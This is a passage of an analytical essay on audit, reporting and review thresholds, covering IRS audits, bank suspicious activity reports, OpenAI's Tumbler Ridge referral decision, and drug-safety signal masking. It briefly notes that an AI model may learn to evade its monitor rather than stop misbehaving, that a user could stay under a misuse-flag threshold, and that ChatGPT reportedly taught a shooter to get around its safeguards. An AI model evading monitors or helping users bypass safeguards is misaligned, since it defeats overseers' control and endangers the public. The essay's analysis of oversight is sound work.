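In September 2023 the head of the IRS, Danny Werfel, told members of Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings on race. Werfel (2023) promised substantially fewer mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and more work on wealthy individuals, large partnerships and corporations. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and tests suggested this change would narrow the racial gap and find more money per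 audit. It was piloting two other ways of selecting claimants for audit. Werfel expected to need several months after the 2024 filing season to judge the effects.

Money (2026) reports that the IRS has since lost nearly a third of its audit staff and plans to rely more on AI. The agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left too few skilled people to support or develop new tools. Harder audits require many of the staff who left, so the losses could push the IRS back towards cheap mail audits. In Black and colleagues' simulations with a budget of only $125 million, choosing returns by predicted dollars found less tax than choosing them by the chance of an error, because the money ran out after relatively few expensive audits.

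### Why targeted audits can't measure the total

Suppose a tax agency uses a risk score to select 100 of 1,000 taxpayers for audit. Those 100 have underpaid by an average of $5,000 each, and the other 900 by $500 each, so the true total is $950,000. The audits find $500,000 and provide no information about the rest. If the agency assumes the others paid in full, its estimate is little more than half the true total, while assuming they resemble the people it audited gives $5 million, more than five times the true total.

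A random sample solves this problem, but the IRS's sample has become much smaller. GAO reports that the IRS randomly audited about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, and about 4,000 for most later years. Since 2019, the IRS has used AI models to help choose the sample. In a typical year it now picks 1,500 returns at random from groups formed by the models, partly to include kinds of error it has rarely seen, and another 2,500 for which the models predict a large amount of tax owed. Every return has some chance of being among the 1,500. But a simple random sample of 1,500 has about three times the margin of error of one of 14,000, and the number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit has dropped from over 2,500 a year to under 500. GAO found that the IRS had no plan for evaluating the new method.

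Random audits also measure only what the examiners can find. The IRS compares examiners who check similar items and estimates what its best examiner would have found on every return. This raises the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion, so nearly half of the official figure is tax that nobody found. The adjustment could still be too low, because it can't include anything the best examiner misses. In one trial, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers looked at returns with incomes above $30 million and generally found different problems from those the programme's usual examiners found. A company that has people review random AI transcripts should expect the same limit, and could look for it by giving some of the same transcripts to a second group with different expertise.

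### Combining targeted and random audits

Henderson and colleagues tested whether the same audits could both recover money and measure the total. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, makes risky returns more likely to be selected without reducing any other return's chance to zero. It works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much tax each return has left out.
2. A formula turns each prediction into a weight. An adjustable setting determines how strongly the weights favour the riskiest returns.
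3. The method sorts returns into bins with similar weights.
4. It draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then picks a return at random from that bin. It repeats this until it has used up the budget.
5. After the audits, it divides each result by the chance that the return had of being selected, as in the correction for unequal review in the worked queue.

The agency can also set a minimum chance of selection for every bin, which makes the estimate steadier but finds less unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues simulated choosing 600 returns a year to audit from more than 10,000, using data from the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. In the simulation, audit results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The table compares two settings of their method with three simpler methods. "Bias" is how far the estimates of average underpayment were from the true value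 on average, and "spread" is how much they varied between repeated runs.

| How the 600 returns were chosen | Tax found | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
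| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Adaptive bin sampling found 5% to 7% less tax than purely targeted audits, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied so much that a typical one was off by about 25% in the steadier setting, counting both bias and spread. The error was 19% for purely targeted audits and 10% for the mixture with one random audit in ten. The mixture had the smallest error because a model used all the past data to fill in the unaudited returns, while adaptive bin sampling started afresh each year.

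Henderson and colleagues still prefer their method for government use because it is unbiased by design. Averaging many estimates shrinks random errors but does not remove a bias, and nobody can know the size of the bias in advance. This matters for an agency whose estimates guide law and budgets, but a company that only wants to know whether a kind of AI failure is common might reasonably accept the mixture. The test also favored targeted audits because it covered around one return in 17. At the real audit rate of well under one in 100, a model that always picks the returns with the highest predictions would learn less about the rest.

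### Auditing people who respond to the rule

So far the taxpayers' errors have been fixed. In practice, some people decide whether to cheat after considering how likely they are to get caught. Economists study this with an inspection game. Suppose that a taxpayer can gain an amount *g* by hiding income. If the IRS audits the return, it takes back the gain and charges a penalty *f*. If the chance of an audit is *p*, the expected profit from cheating is:

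(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *f*

Cheating stops being profitable when this is zero or less, which happens when:

*p* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *f*)

If the penalty equals the gain, the IRS has to audit half of all returns to make cheating unprofitable. At the 2019 audit rate of 0.29%, the penalty would have to be more than 340 times the gain. The formula also assumes that an audit always finds the hidden income. If audits find it only half the time, the required audit rate doubles, so with a penalty equal to the gain, the IRS would have to audit every return.

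Taxpayers voluntarily pay about 85% of what they owe on time, although by this reasoning almost everyone should cheat. Some are honest, and others dislike the risk. The type of income also matters. According to GAO, people misreport about 1% of income when employers withhold tax from it and report it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. A worker who leaves out a salary will probably get caught without an audit, because a computer can compare the return with the employer's report. For that income, *p* is close to one. Cheap automatic checks against independent records therefore prevent much cheating that auditors could never reach.

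If nobody cheated, the agency could save money by not auditing, but then cheating would become profitable again. In the standard solution, both sides therefore randomize. The agency audits with probability *g* ÷ (*g* + *f*). If an audit costs *c*, the taxpayer cheats with probability *c* ÷ (*g* + *f*), so an audit's expected return equals its cost. The agency can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it, even in years when its auditors find little.

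A fixed public ranking wastes much of this deterrent effect. Suppose that 1,000 taxpayers could each gain $1,000 by cheating, and the IRS can do 100 audits. If it publishes a ranking and audits the top 100, those 100 will be honest, and the other 900 can cheat without risk. The auditors will find no cheating and learn nothing about the 900. Some of the 100 may also change what they report so that they drop down the ranking.

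| How the IRS uses 100 audits | Taxpayers deterred if the penalty is $1,000 | Taxpayers deterred if the penalty is $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits the top 100 of a public ranking | 100 | 100 |
| Picks at random from the top 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Picks at random from all 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

With the lower penalty, a person is deterred only by a 50% chance of an audit, so spreading the audits over everyone, which gives each person a 10% chance, deters nobody. With the higher penalty, a 10% chance is just enough. The best plan spreads audits as widely as possible without letting the chance fall below the level that deters. Keeping the ranking secret has a similar effect to picking at random, if taxpayers can't work out the ranking. The IRS limits what researchers may publish about its methods for this reason, although a tax preparer with thousands of clients could learn a lot from which ones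 are audited.

Computer scientists have extended this reasoning to many targets. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organisation that commits to where it will inspect and how severely it will punish, after which a potential violator chooses the best response. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) adds several inspectors who can each check only some cases, such as managers who review only their own staff.

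These models fit security alerts less well. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) explains that they assume the attacker knows the exact list of targets in advance, but nobody can predict which false alarms will appear on a given day. In 2017 Laszka and colleagues published the first game-theoretic model of alert prioritisation, in which the defender ranks types of alert before knowing how many will arrive. The defender investigates every alert of a higher-priority type before any of a lower-priority type, so too many false alarms in the high-priority types can use up the whole budget. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies similar reasoning to would-be violators inside an organisation, who weigh what they could gain against the chance and consequences of getting caught.

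Real audits may uncover only part of the truth, and the theory is still weak on this case. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves it for future work. The paper derives the best audit policies under the cautious assumption that, when the people audited might settle into several patterns of behaviour, they settle into the one that is worst for the auditor.

### Taxpayers and AI agents

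Like the IRS, a company that monitors AI agents has a fixed review budget and learns the truth about a case only when someone examines it. A monitor trained to find any rule-breaking may fill the review queue with small, easily recognised violations, as happened with tax returns when a model predicted the chance of an error. Random reviews could also supply training data for the company's next monitor, as random audits do for the IRS's risk score.

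Deterrence is much less likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent has no money to lose, and unless its developer gives it a memory, it may not know that an earlier run of the same model was caught. The formula for the audit rate is no use to the developer if the agent does not weigh gains against penalties. Developers can instead retrain the model or restrict its access. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so developers who understand one failure well can correct all of them, whereas auditing one taxpayer corrects one return. Retraining has a problem similar to that of a public ranking, because a model that developers correct only when a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the misbehaviour.

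The theory applies more directly to people who misuse AI systems, since they can lose their accounts or face prosecution. Anthropic's system for detecting misuse sends an account to the safety team if it gets several high-priority flags in a day. A customer who knew how many flags lead to a review could avoid one by staying below that number every day, unless the team also reviewed some of the remaining accounts at random.

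## Reports to authorities: banks and AI companies

Banks and AI companies have less reason to limit their reports to the authorities than the IRS has to limit its audits. The IRS pays for its own audits, but someone else pays to investigate a report from a bank or AI company. The bank or AI company may also take the blame for not reporting someone who turns out to be a criminal.

### Suspicious activity reports

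US banks send two main kinds of report about their customers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that lets police and other agencies search the reports. A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Criminals evade this fixed rule by splitting large sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Since 1996 banks have therefore also had to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), which depend on judgement. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank must file a SAR if transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for example, the customer is structuring.

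Banks do a lot of triage before they file suspicious activity reports (SARs). *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a bank lobby group called the Bank Policy Institute, found that participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept records, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for the whole group, one alert in 625 led to an enquiry. The true rate of use is probably higher, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and because the lobby group wants lighter rules and so has a reason to show low use.

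### Takáts's model of crying wolf

A bank can face a large fine for failing to report a money launderer, but it isn't fined for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how this affects reporting. The bank can pay to monitor its transactions, which gives it a strong or a weak suspicion about each one. It then decides whether to report. The authority can't see how strong the suspicion was, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank reported. If the authority uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

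Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions are money laundering and that the bank's monitoring is right 90% of the time. The bank will have a strong suspicion about 90 of the launderers and 990 honest customers. It will have only a weak suspicion about the other ten launderers and 8,910 honest customers. Strong suspicions are then right 8.3% of the time, and weak ones 0.11%. It pays the bank to report a weak suspicion if:

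chance of laundering × chance that the authority uncovers it without a report × fine > cost of filing

If filing costs $50 and the authority uncovers 1% of unreported laundering, the bank will report even its weak suspicions once the fine exceeds about $4.5 million. But if monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a fine below about $170,000 makes it cheaper not to monitor at all.

In the model, the authority investigates each group of transactions in proportion to the chance of finding laundering there. With these numbers, it carries out 892 investigations whatever the bank does.

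| What the bank reports | Reports | Share that are laundering | Investigations | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 892 | 9 |
| Strong suspicions only | 1,080 | 8.3% | 892 | 67 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 1% | 892 | 9 |

A bank that reports everything helps the authority no more than one that reports nothing, because neither tells it where to look. So as the fine increases from zero, the number of launderers caught rises and then falls. Real suspicions vary more in strength, so a real bank would gradually report weaker ones as fines rose.

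The model has two less obvious implications. First, fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. The authority will then investigate more, including transactions that nobody reported, so the bank is more likely to be caught for failing to report and a smaller fine has the same effect. Second, cheaper reporting can do damage. If software cut the cost of filing from $50 to $5, a fine of about $450,000, instead of $4.5 million, would be enough to make the bank report everything. Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs* quotes an expert who expects AI agents to guarantee more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer".

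Takáts's main remedy is to lower the fines. Regulators could also promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period, or charge a fee for each report. Each extra report makes the others less informative, and a fee would make the bank pay for that. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to report selectively.

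### The evidence on fines

US fines and reports both rose steeply in the years Takáts studied. FinCEN's fines for failures to report went from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made the failure to detect terrorist money a national scandal, and Congress passed the Patriot Act, which raised fines further. The number of SARs filed each year by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN itself complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions to protect themselves, whether or not the transactions were suspicious.

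These trends are consistent with the model but don't confirm it. The fall in prosecutions began before the Patriot Act, and investigators may have been busy with terrorism after 2001. The figures also count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out fraud and drug cases that a SAR helped to solve. The evidence that banks filed defensively is stronger than the evidence that this did harm.

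Italian data suggest otherwise. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Both results could be right, since Takáts's model also predicts that pressure helps when banks initially report too little. Inspectors may also encourage better monitoring in a way that a fine for one missed customer does not.

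### How many reports anyone uses

Reporting has kept growing. Financial institutions filed 2.3 million SARs in 2019, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), and 4.8 million, or about 13,000 a day, in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That year they also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, and FinCEN's penalties totaled more than $1.3 billion.

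Nobody knows how many SARs are useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), a law firm's blog post, counted about 13,000 FBI and IRS cases with some connection to SARs, equal to less than 0.3% of that year's reports. The post calls the comparison imperfect because other agencies use SARs too. One case can also draw on many reports. FinCEN's figures for 2025 allow a slightly better estimate, with about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, naming people under investigation in five FBI programmes.

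The authorities reply that a report nobody reads today may matter in a later search. FinCEN says its data helps investigators link a suspect's addresses, associates and habits. Agencies searched the database 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year. Of the criminal investigations the IRS opened that year, 88.6% had at least one bank report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% had started from a report. So investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect.

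The ability to search stored reports later is a good answer to part of Takáts's argument. In Takáts's model, reports compete for investigators' time, but a stored report takes up none until a search finds it. A weak report about someone the police later arrest can be useful, even if it would have been a poor reason to start an investigation.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies opened 5.7% of currency transaction reports through FinCEN's portal within three years of filing. For reports from 2014, the share had reached 7.6% after nine years. Later searches add to the total, but more than 90% of the reports had still not been opened through the portal. The count leaves out searches on agencies' own systems, and agencies probably open a larger share of SARs because those involve some suspicion.

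As warnings, SARs still compete for reviewers' attention. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* quotes an IRS investigator on the problem: "If everything is important, then nothing is important". According to the IRS, review teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to choose which reports to act on. If the 4.8 million reports were spread evenly, each team would receive about 200 per working day.

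### FinCEN's attempt to reduce filings

In October 2025 FinCEN and four bank regulators told banks that they need not file a SAR just because a customer's transactions are close to $10,000, carry out a separate review of a customer after each SAR, or record why they decided not to file one. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible, said that SARs should help law enforcement instead of "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025).

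None of this changes the law or the fines, so a nervous bank can carry on as before. The third point could still make a difference. If staff have to write a justification for every report they don't file, filing may be the easier choice. Removing that work makes it easier not to file, which has a similar effect to charging a fee for reports. The 2025 total can't show whether it worked, because the fiscal year had ended nine days earlier.

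Reports about structuring may also be more useful than FinCEN's first point suggests. GAO found that agencies opened structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022, although some of these will have been repeat views. Banks will do no harm if they stop filing on innocent customers, but they might if they look less closely at sums near $10,000.

Inflation can also lower a threshold without anyone deciding to. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1972 and would be about $73,000 in 2023 prices. Adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of currency transaction reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Yet in GAO's survey, about 76% of law enforcement agencies thought raising the threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. They may be right, but neither they nor the banks pay the full cost of a report,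 because banks pay for the filing and agencies pay for the investigating.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

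OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to the police.

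The reviewers had noticed the flag. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police. This resembles the Target breach, where staff looked at an urgent alert and misjudged it. A larger review budget would probably not have changed the outcome, but a lower threshold for notifying the police might have.

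The ban also left OpenAI knowing less about the user. After the police released the suspect's name, the company discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

### How the threshold moved

O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would refer it to the police. The company had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to make its criteria more flexible, and a case can now qualify even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still gives the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is close to the old rule's, but reviewers now need less evidence to decide that a case meets it.

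The shooting may not have caused this change. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, which suggests that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. If so, the reviewers could have applied the new criteria to accounts they had banned under the old ones, but O'Leary did not say whether they had.

The shooting added a great deal of pressure. OpenAI promised Canada that it would strengthen the criteria further, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically reassess how sensitive its automated detection should be. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, alleging that it had failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026) reports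 that the province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable.

Outsiders still can't judge how strong the warning signs were in June 2025. The attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist later published some of the chats. In October the company was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

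One missed case can lower the reporting threshold for everyone because failures to report attract much more attention than unnecessary reports. A company's failure to report a killer is widely reported in the news. A pointless police visit is unlikely to make the news, and an investigator's wasted afternoon almost never does. The threshold therefore falls with each scandal, and there is little pressure to raise it again. FinCEN complained about defensive filing in 2005 and was still trying to discourage low-value reports 20 years later.

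### The case for referring more accounts

The best argument for a lower threshold is that eight people died and a phone call takes very little effort. People who plan an attack have no reason to give a chatbot the target, means and date, so a rule that requires those details will miss many of these people. The police can also combine a weak warning with information OpenAI can't see, such as earlier emergency calls or a gun licence. Once the company has decided an account is dangerous enough to ban, closing it without telling anyone doesn't make its user any less dangerous.

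Supporters can also point to the duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient, and in that case the patient had told his therapist he planned to kill a particular woman. OpenAI's reviewers read messages from strangers, who may be writing a novel. The old threshold, which required a credible and imminent plan, was arguably closer to the court's rule than the new one is.

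Hindsight makes the June 2025 decision look easier than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think the outcome was more predictable than people who don't know. Judging the decision fairly would require reading the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content around the same time, most of whose owners presumably hurt nobody. Still, the employees debated the case before anyone knew the outcome, so it must have looked unusual even then.

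Referrals can also harm the people reported. Police need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a user's data from OpenAI, according to its *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025). When the company volunteers the information, no judge reviews the case first. An unexpected visit from armed officers can go badly, especially if the person is in a mental health crisis. Other users may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that the company wanted to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals, according to CGTN (2026).

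Even a perfect referral rule would address only part of what may have gone wrong. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

### Who reads the referrals

Takáts's model fits OpenAI's position in some ways. The company faces lawsuits for staying silent, and the police do the work of following up its referrals. But OpenAI has more reason than a bank to hold back, because users who fear it will report them may leave. The risk of losing them works a little like Takáts's fee. A referral can also include the conversation, so the police can judge for themselves how worrying it is.

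It is unknown whether the police are already receiving too many referrals. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April statement gives the number of accounts that OpenAI refers, and without it nobody can calculate how many referrals were justified. The answer would depend on how many referrals a given threshold produces and how many future attackers they include. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI's reviewers examine 10,000 worrying accounts a year and that five of the owners will go on to attack someone. A high threshold leads to 200 referrals, including two of the five, and a low threshold leads to 4,000, including four.

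| | Attackers found if police can check every referral | Attackers found if police can check 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold, 200 referrals | 2 | 2 |
| Low threshold, 4,000 referrals in no order | 4 | 1 |
| Low threshold, with the strongest 200 marked | 4 | 2.4 |

If the police have the time, the lower threshold lets them find two more attackers but requires 3,800 more checks. At ten hours per check, each extra attacker found takes 19,000 hours, or about 11 officers working for a year. Many people would think that worthwhile if it prevented another Tumbler Ridge, although the police can't always stop an attacker they have found. About 3,800 other people would also have to explain themselves to the police.

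If the police can check only 1,000 referrals and take them in no particular order, the lower threshold halves the number of attackers they find. This is Takáts's result on a smaller scale. The loss disappears if OpenAI marks its strongest cases, because the police can read those first and then use their remaining time on the others. Grading referrals would therefore be a better safeguard than a fee, which would be hard to defend the first time a company chose not to report a killer because of the expense. The grades would need checking against what the police found, which is feedback that banks have never had.

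Blaming a company for not reporting what it found can also discourage it from looking. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of failing to act on chats the company had flagged. A company that never scanned its users' conversations couldn't face that accusation, because it would have flagged nothing. In Takáts's model, a bank can't avoid fines by not monitoring, because it pays the fine for missed laundering either way. A law that punished AI companies only for failing to act on what they knew would give them a reason not to monitor, and a duty to report AI incidents to regulators could have the same effect.

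Inspections like those in Italy would avoid this, because an inspector can penalise poor monitoring before anyone is hurt. The inspector could read a random sample of the accounts OpenAI banned but did not refer, and some it never flagged, to check whether the reviewers had applied their own criteria. This would test the threshold on ordinary cases as well as the well-known one.

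## Databases of drug side effects and AI incidents

Drug regulators seldom act on one report of a side effect, because patients fall ill for many reasons and a single case rarely shows that a drug was to blame. They look for patterns across many reports, and reports about one notorious drug can distort those patterns even if they take up no reviewer's time.

### How reports become a signal

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps its reports of drug side effects in a database called FAERS, and the World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, combines reports from many countries. *Influence of differential source patterns in the detection of signals* explains that the reports come from doctors, pharmacists, patients and lawyers. Most of these people have no duty to report. FAERS also lacks a reliable count of how many people take each drug, as *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of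 adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* points out, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

Analysts get around this by comparing each drug's reports with those of other drugs. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the effect ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

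If 6% of a drug's reports mention dizziness, compared with 2% for all other drugs, the ratio is 3. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed calling a result a signal when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the result. Many analysts still use these thresholds. A signal is only a reason to investigate, because a high ratio may reflect people's reporting habits rather than the drug's effects.

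Experts then have to decide which signals to examine first. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains VigiBase, ranks them with a method called vigiRank. According to *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase*, vigiRank makes a conclusive review more likely because it takes account of how informative the reports are as well as how disproportionate the reporting is. Three of the concerns the centre found this way in children's reports later appeared on product labels.

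### How one drug can hide another

Suppose drug A has 1,000 reports, 20 of which mention bleeding. All other drugs together have 99,000 reports, and 1,980 of them mention bleeding. But 1,100 of those 1,980 come from one notorious drug with only 2,000 reports in total.

| | Reports | Reports of bleeding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| All other drugs | 99,000 | 1,980 | 2.0% |
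| All other drugs except the notorious one | 97,000 | 880 | 0.9% |

Drug A's ratio is 2.0% divided by 2.0%, or 1.0, so there is no signal. Without the notorious drug, the ratio would be about 2.2, which is above the threshold. The notorious drug hides drug A's signal by raising the bleeding rate that drug A is compared against, an effect called masking.

The notorious drug's own ratio is about 60, and the regulator presumably knows about its bleeding problem already. Yet each further report of bleeding from the drug makes other drugs look safer. If the notorious drug has 900 reports of other effects, drug A's ratio falls below 2 once the notorious drug has more than 100 reports of bleeding.

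Reports of one side effect can also mask another side effect of the same drug. If drug A received another 1,000 reports, all about nausea, bleeding would make up only 1% of its reports. Its ratio for bleeding would then fall from 2.2 to 1.1, even with the notorious drug removed, although the number of patients who bled would be the same.

In the queues described earlier, alarming cases crowded out others because reviewers ran out of time. Masking would happen even if the regulator had unlimited staff, because staff investigate only drugs that produce a signal, and drug A never does.

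### Masking in real databases

Masking appears to be uncommon in large databases. In 2010 Wang and colleagues looked for it in US reports from 2001 to 2005, covering 63 kinds of side effect. The original analysis produced 8,719 signals. Depending on the method, removing the drugs most likely to mask others revealed 38 to 156 more, an increase of less than 2%. None of the new signals had strong outside evidence that the drug caused the effect.

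In 2014 Maignen and colleagues studied the databases of the European regulator and the drug company Pfizer, and also found that important masking was rare and mainly affected side effects with few reports. This makes sense, because the notorious drug in the example accounts for more than half of all bleeding reports. With thousands of drugs on the market, one drug is unlikely to account for that much of a common complaint such as bleeding, but it could easily do so for a rare one. Strong signals are also still detectable despite masking. If 50 of drug A's reports mentioned bleeding instead of 20, drug A's ratio would be 2.5 even with the notorious drug included.

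These results don't rule out a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues tested every drug in turn on a small part of the data, they found up to ten times as many hidden signals, but that method is too slow for routine use. A single product also has more influence in a database with fewer drugs, such as one company's.

*A stratification method based on clustering* treats masking as a bigger problem. It compared the signals from almost 1.1 million Chinese records with 12,493 combinations of drug and side effect already on product labels, and counted every known combination that produced no signal as masked. This definition is too broad, because a known side effect can also fail to produce a signal when few people report it.

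Analysts can check for masking by changing which drugs they compare. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another. More than half of the reports concerned methylphenidate, which might explain why that drug showed no strong signals. The researchers therefore compared it with all the drugs in children's reports, and it still showed none.

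### Reports after a warning

Publicity can make a drug look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, ten of which mention liver injury, and liver injury also appears in 1% of reports for other drugs. The regulator then warns doctors about liver injury. The number of patients injured stays the same, but doctors who used to report 5% of these injuries now report 15%. The drug now has 30 reports of liver injury among 1,020, and the ratio of its share to that of other drugs rises from 1.0 to 2.9.

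Pariente and colleagues called this notoriety bias in a 2007 study of how safety alerts affect such ratios. Later research gives likely examples. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse events associated with endothelin receptor antagonists* found that reports about ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, rose sharply in 2015, when clinical guidelines endorsed the drug and the media covered it widely. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, can lead to a rare and often fatal brain infection. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* suggests that intense coverage of that infection probably increased reporting of it, and that doctors may report it more readily than less severe infections anyway.

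The effect can spread to similar drugs. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls this spillover. It also describes the Weber effect, in which reports rise just after a drug goes on sale and then decline. Notoriety can also cause masking, because the extra reports about the drug in the news raise the average against which analysts compare every other drug.

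The simplest correction for notoriety is to analyse only the reports that arrived before the warning. For masking, analysts can remove the dominant drug and recalculate, although this can also weaken genuine signals. They can compare a drug only with others for similar conditions, as *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* did, but earlier studies of vaccines found that narrower comparisons missed more real problems. An analyst who tries enough comparisons will also find some signals by chance. The best check is a source that counts everyone who took the drug, such as a clinical trial or medical records, but these are often too small to reveal rare effects.

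### What AI incident databases contain

AI incident databases have fewer reports than drug side effect databases and rely much more on the news. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, and its editors decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. AIAAIC, a third collection, also depends largely on published reports.

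*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record, and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident.

Almost every filter could screen out the edited test incident described at the start. Customers may not notice that other people can see their accounts. If they do notice, they will probably blame an ordinary software fault. The company may record the fault without mentioning the agent, and it has little reason to tell a journalist.

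Differences at each filter compound. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a dramatic harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and a quiet harm has a 30% chance. About 26% of the dramatic harms would reach the database, compared with about 0.07% of the quiet ones. If the database then held equal numbers of both, the quiet harms would have been about 360 times as common in reality. According to the framework, the biases should multiply in this way, with sudden, novel harms to well-resourced English speakers most likely to get through and slow, diffuse harms to marginalised people least likely.

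*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC and China for 5.9%. Tesla had the most incidents of any company in the AI Incident Database, with 39, which may reflect interest in the company and in car crashes as much as its technology. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial cases, and that very few of the incidents they cover reach the database. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest, because one contributor often submits most of them.

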